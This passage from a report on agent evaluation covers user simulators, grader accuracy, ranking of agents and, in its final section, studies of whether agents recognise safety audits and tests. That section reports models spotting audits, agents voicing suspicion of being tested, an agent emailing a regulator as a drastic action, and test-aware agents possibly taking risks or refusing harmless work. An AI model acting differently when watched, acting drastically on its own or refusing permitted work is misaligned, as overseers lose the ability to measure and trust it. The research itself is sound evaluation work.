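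Their other findings don't have this problem. Changing only the model that played the customer raised the agent's success rate on all 115 retail tasks from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That difference is larger than the average loss in RealSWE, so testers need to use the same simulator for originals and variants. The agent also succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 people. A simulated customer with only one way of writing can't reveal a gap like this.

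The human results also need some caution, because the participants were playing a role. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. Some participants had presumably misread their brief or skipped part of it. Real customers can be vague about what they want, but they have no brief to follow, so the drop in success with human role-players may overstate the drop with real customers.

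The grader's accuracy is also uncertain. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, people judged 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures to be successful, and a third of those it marked as successes to be failed or only partly successful. Customers don't see the database, so they may be wrong, but a success rate under this grader is a poor guide to their satisfaction.

Prompting the simulator to act more like a person has had mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling it to be less polite narrowed the gap for some of the worst-matched groups. Zhou, Sun and colleagues wrote a persona based on everything they had learned about human customers and tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some of the simulator's habits became more like people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the agent's success rates moved further from the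 rates it had with human customers.

### Whether simulators rank agents correctly

A simulator that is too easy might still put agents in the right order, which is often all a developer needs. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* with nine agents that build things such as web apps and games. They ranked the agents by how satisfied real users seemed, using about 1,000 sessions per agent, and compared this ranking with those from six simulators that replayed 351 other sessions. The best simulator had a Kendall's τ of 0.67, which without ties means it ordered 30 of the 36 pairs of agents correctly. A simulator built on Claude Sonnet 5 had a τ of 0.44, or 26 correct pairs, even though it resembled real users more closely on the study's measures of behaviour.

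One reason for wrong rankings is that simulated users can be too easily pleased. In one session, the user wanted a logo and a banner. One agent delivered image files and another delivered only text prompts for making them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results "perfect". Simulated users can also do the agent's work. A real user complained that a program was "just like not updating", while at another point in the same project, the simulated user identified the faulty line of code and explained how to fix it. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the simulator, simulated users' messages contained code about 3.5 times as often as real users' messages did.

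Simulated users can seem human without making all the requests that real users made. In *SWE-Together*, four people saw pairs of sessions, one with the real user and one with a simulated user, and had to pick the real one. They picked the simulated one in 46% of 312 judgments, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But by the benchmark's own measure, the simulated users generally expressed only 71% to 74% of what the original users had asked for.

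Two smaller comparisons also found that simulators often get the content wrong. *TellOnce* (2026) used 790 moments from five researchers' work with coding agents. Its simulator was good at deciding when to correct the agent, with an F1 score of 0.906, but its corrections matched the researcher's actual complaint only 67% of the time. In *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026), a judge model compared 171 simulated follow-up messages with the developers' own. About 60% of the simulated messages contained all the same requirements, 30% shared some of them and 11% shared none.

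Existing measures of simulator quality don't reliably catch these faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted ten, such as swapping the user's goal or telling the simulated user to approve broken work. Three earlier sets of measures, including the one from *SWE-Together*, each detected five or six. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but they had designed it with these faults in mind. It also failed to distinguish good simulators from bad ones in some harder tests. For instance, conversations in which simulated users stopped too early looked more realistic on average, because the normal simulator talked for longer than real users do.

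Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise, which is to compare agents broadly with simulators and then have people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and a range of difficulty. If the ranking changes, the tester should not trust the simulated one. For a robustness test, the people should work with both originals and variants, so that the tester can check whether rewording lowers performance about as much with people as with simulators.

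### Whether agents recognise a test

An agent might also notice that a request is artificial and behave differently because of it. The best measurements come from safety audits, in which one model invents a scenario, plays the user and the tools, and tries to provoke bad behaviour from another. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) paired transcripts from audits with transcripts from real use and asked the tested model which in each pair was more realistic. The table shows how often it chose the audit, which would be about 50% if it couldn't tell them apart.

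| Tested model | Ordinary audits | Refined audits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

For the refined audits, the auditing model drafted four versions of each message or tool result. A copy of the tested model criticised each draft twice, suggested how to make it more realistic, and then picked the most convincing version. This helped with every model, but all four could still usually spot the audit. It cost about as much as extending an ordinary audit from 30 turns to 235. In coding tests, placing the model inside software that developers actually use raised the figure from 9% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only from 2% to 3% for Claude Opus 4.8.

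These percentages measure what models can detect when asked, not how often they think about it unprompted, which seems to be less common. In *Trilemma* (2026), which placed agents built on open models in a simulated office, 222 of 350 agents never voiced any awareness that the setting was artificial. Another 38 treated it as simulated, mostly after noticing that the clock was simulated, but went no further. The other 90 said they suspected that they were in a test or that the people around them weren't real. An agent can suspect something without writing it down.

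Three of the models behaved worse in the refined audits than in ordinary ones, and GPT-5.5 behaved better. The refinement also made the scenarios longer and more gradual and their harmful requests less blunt, so the differences in behaviour can't be assumed to come from the models no longer recognising a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 improved largely because the refined scenarios no longer contained situations that had led it to take drastic actions, such as emailing a regulator.

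Refinement made the audits drift from their assigned purpose, most of all with GPT-5.5, which took that purpose into account in its criticism only about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 4.8. Filtering variants for realism could cause the same problem. A filter applied to Mei Davis's message might favour versions that drop her request for both exact amounts, since few customers ask for that. The tester should therefore repeat the checks for meaning after any step that makes variants more realistic.

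It is much less clear whether recognising a test affects how agents handle ordinary tasks, such as returning a water bottle. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, argues that it could bias safety results in either direction. An agent that thinks it is being tested on performance may take more risks to finish the task, and one that suspects a safety test may refuse harmless work. This is only reasoning, and none of these studies measured whether recognising a test changes how often an agent completes a reworded request.

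Comparing variants with originals should offer some protection against the agent behaving differently when it recognises a test. If it recognises both as tests and tries equally hard on both, the measured difference in performance should change little. The comparison can mislead if one looks more artificial than the other, as a message full of random capitals might. A tester could check for this by mixing originals, variants and real customer messages, asking the tested model which ones came from a test, and checking whether rewording lowers performance mainly on the variants it picked out.
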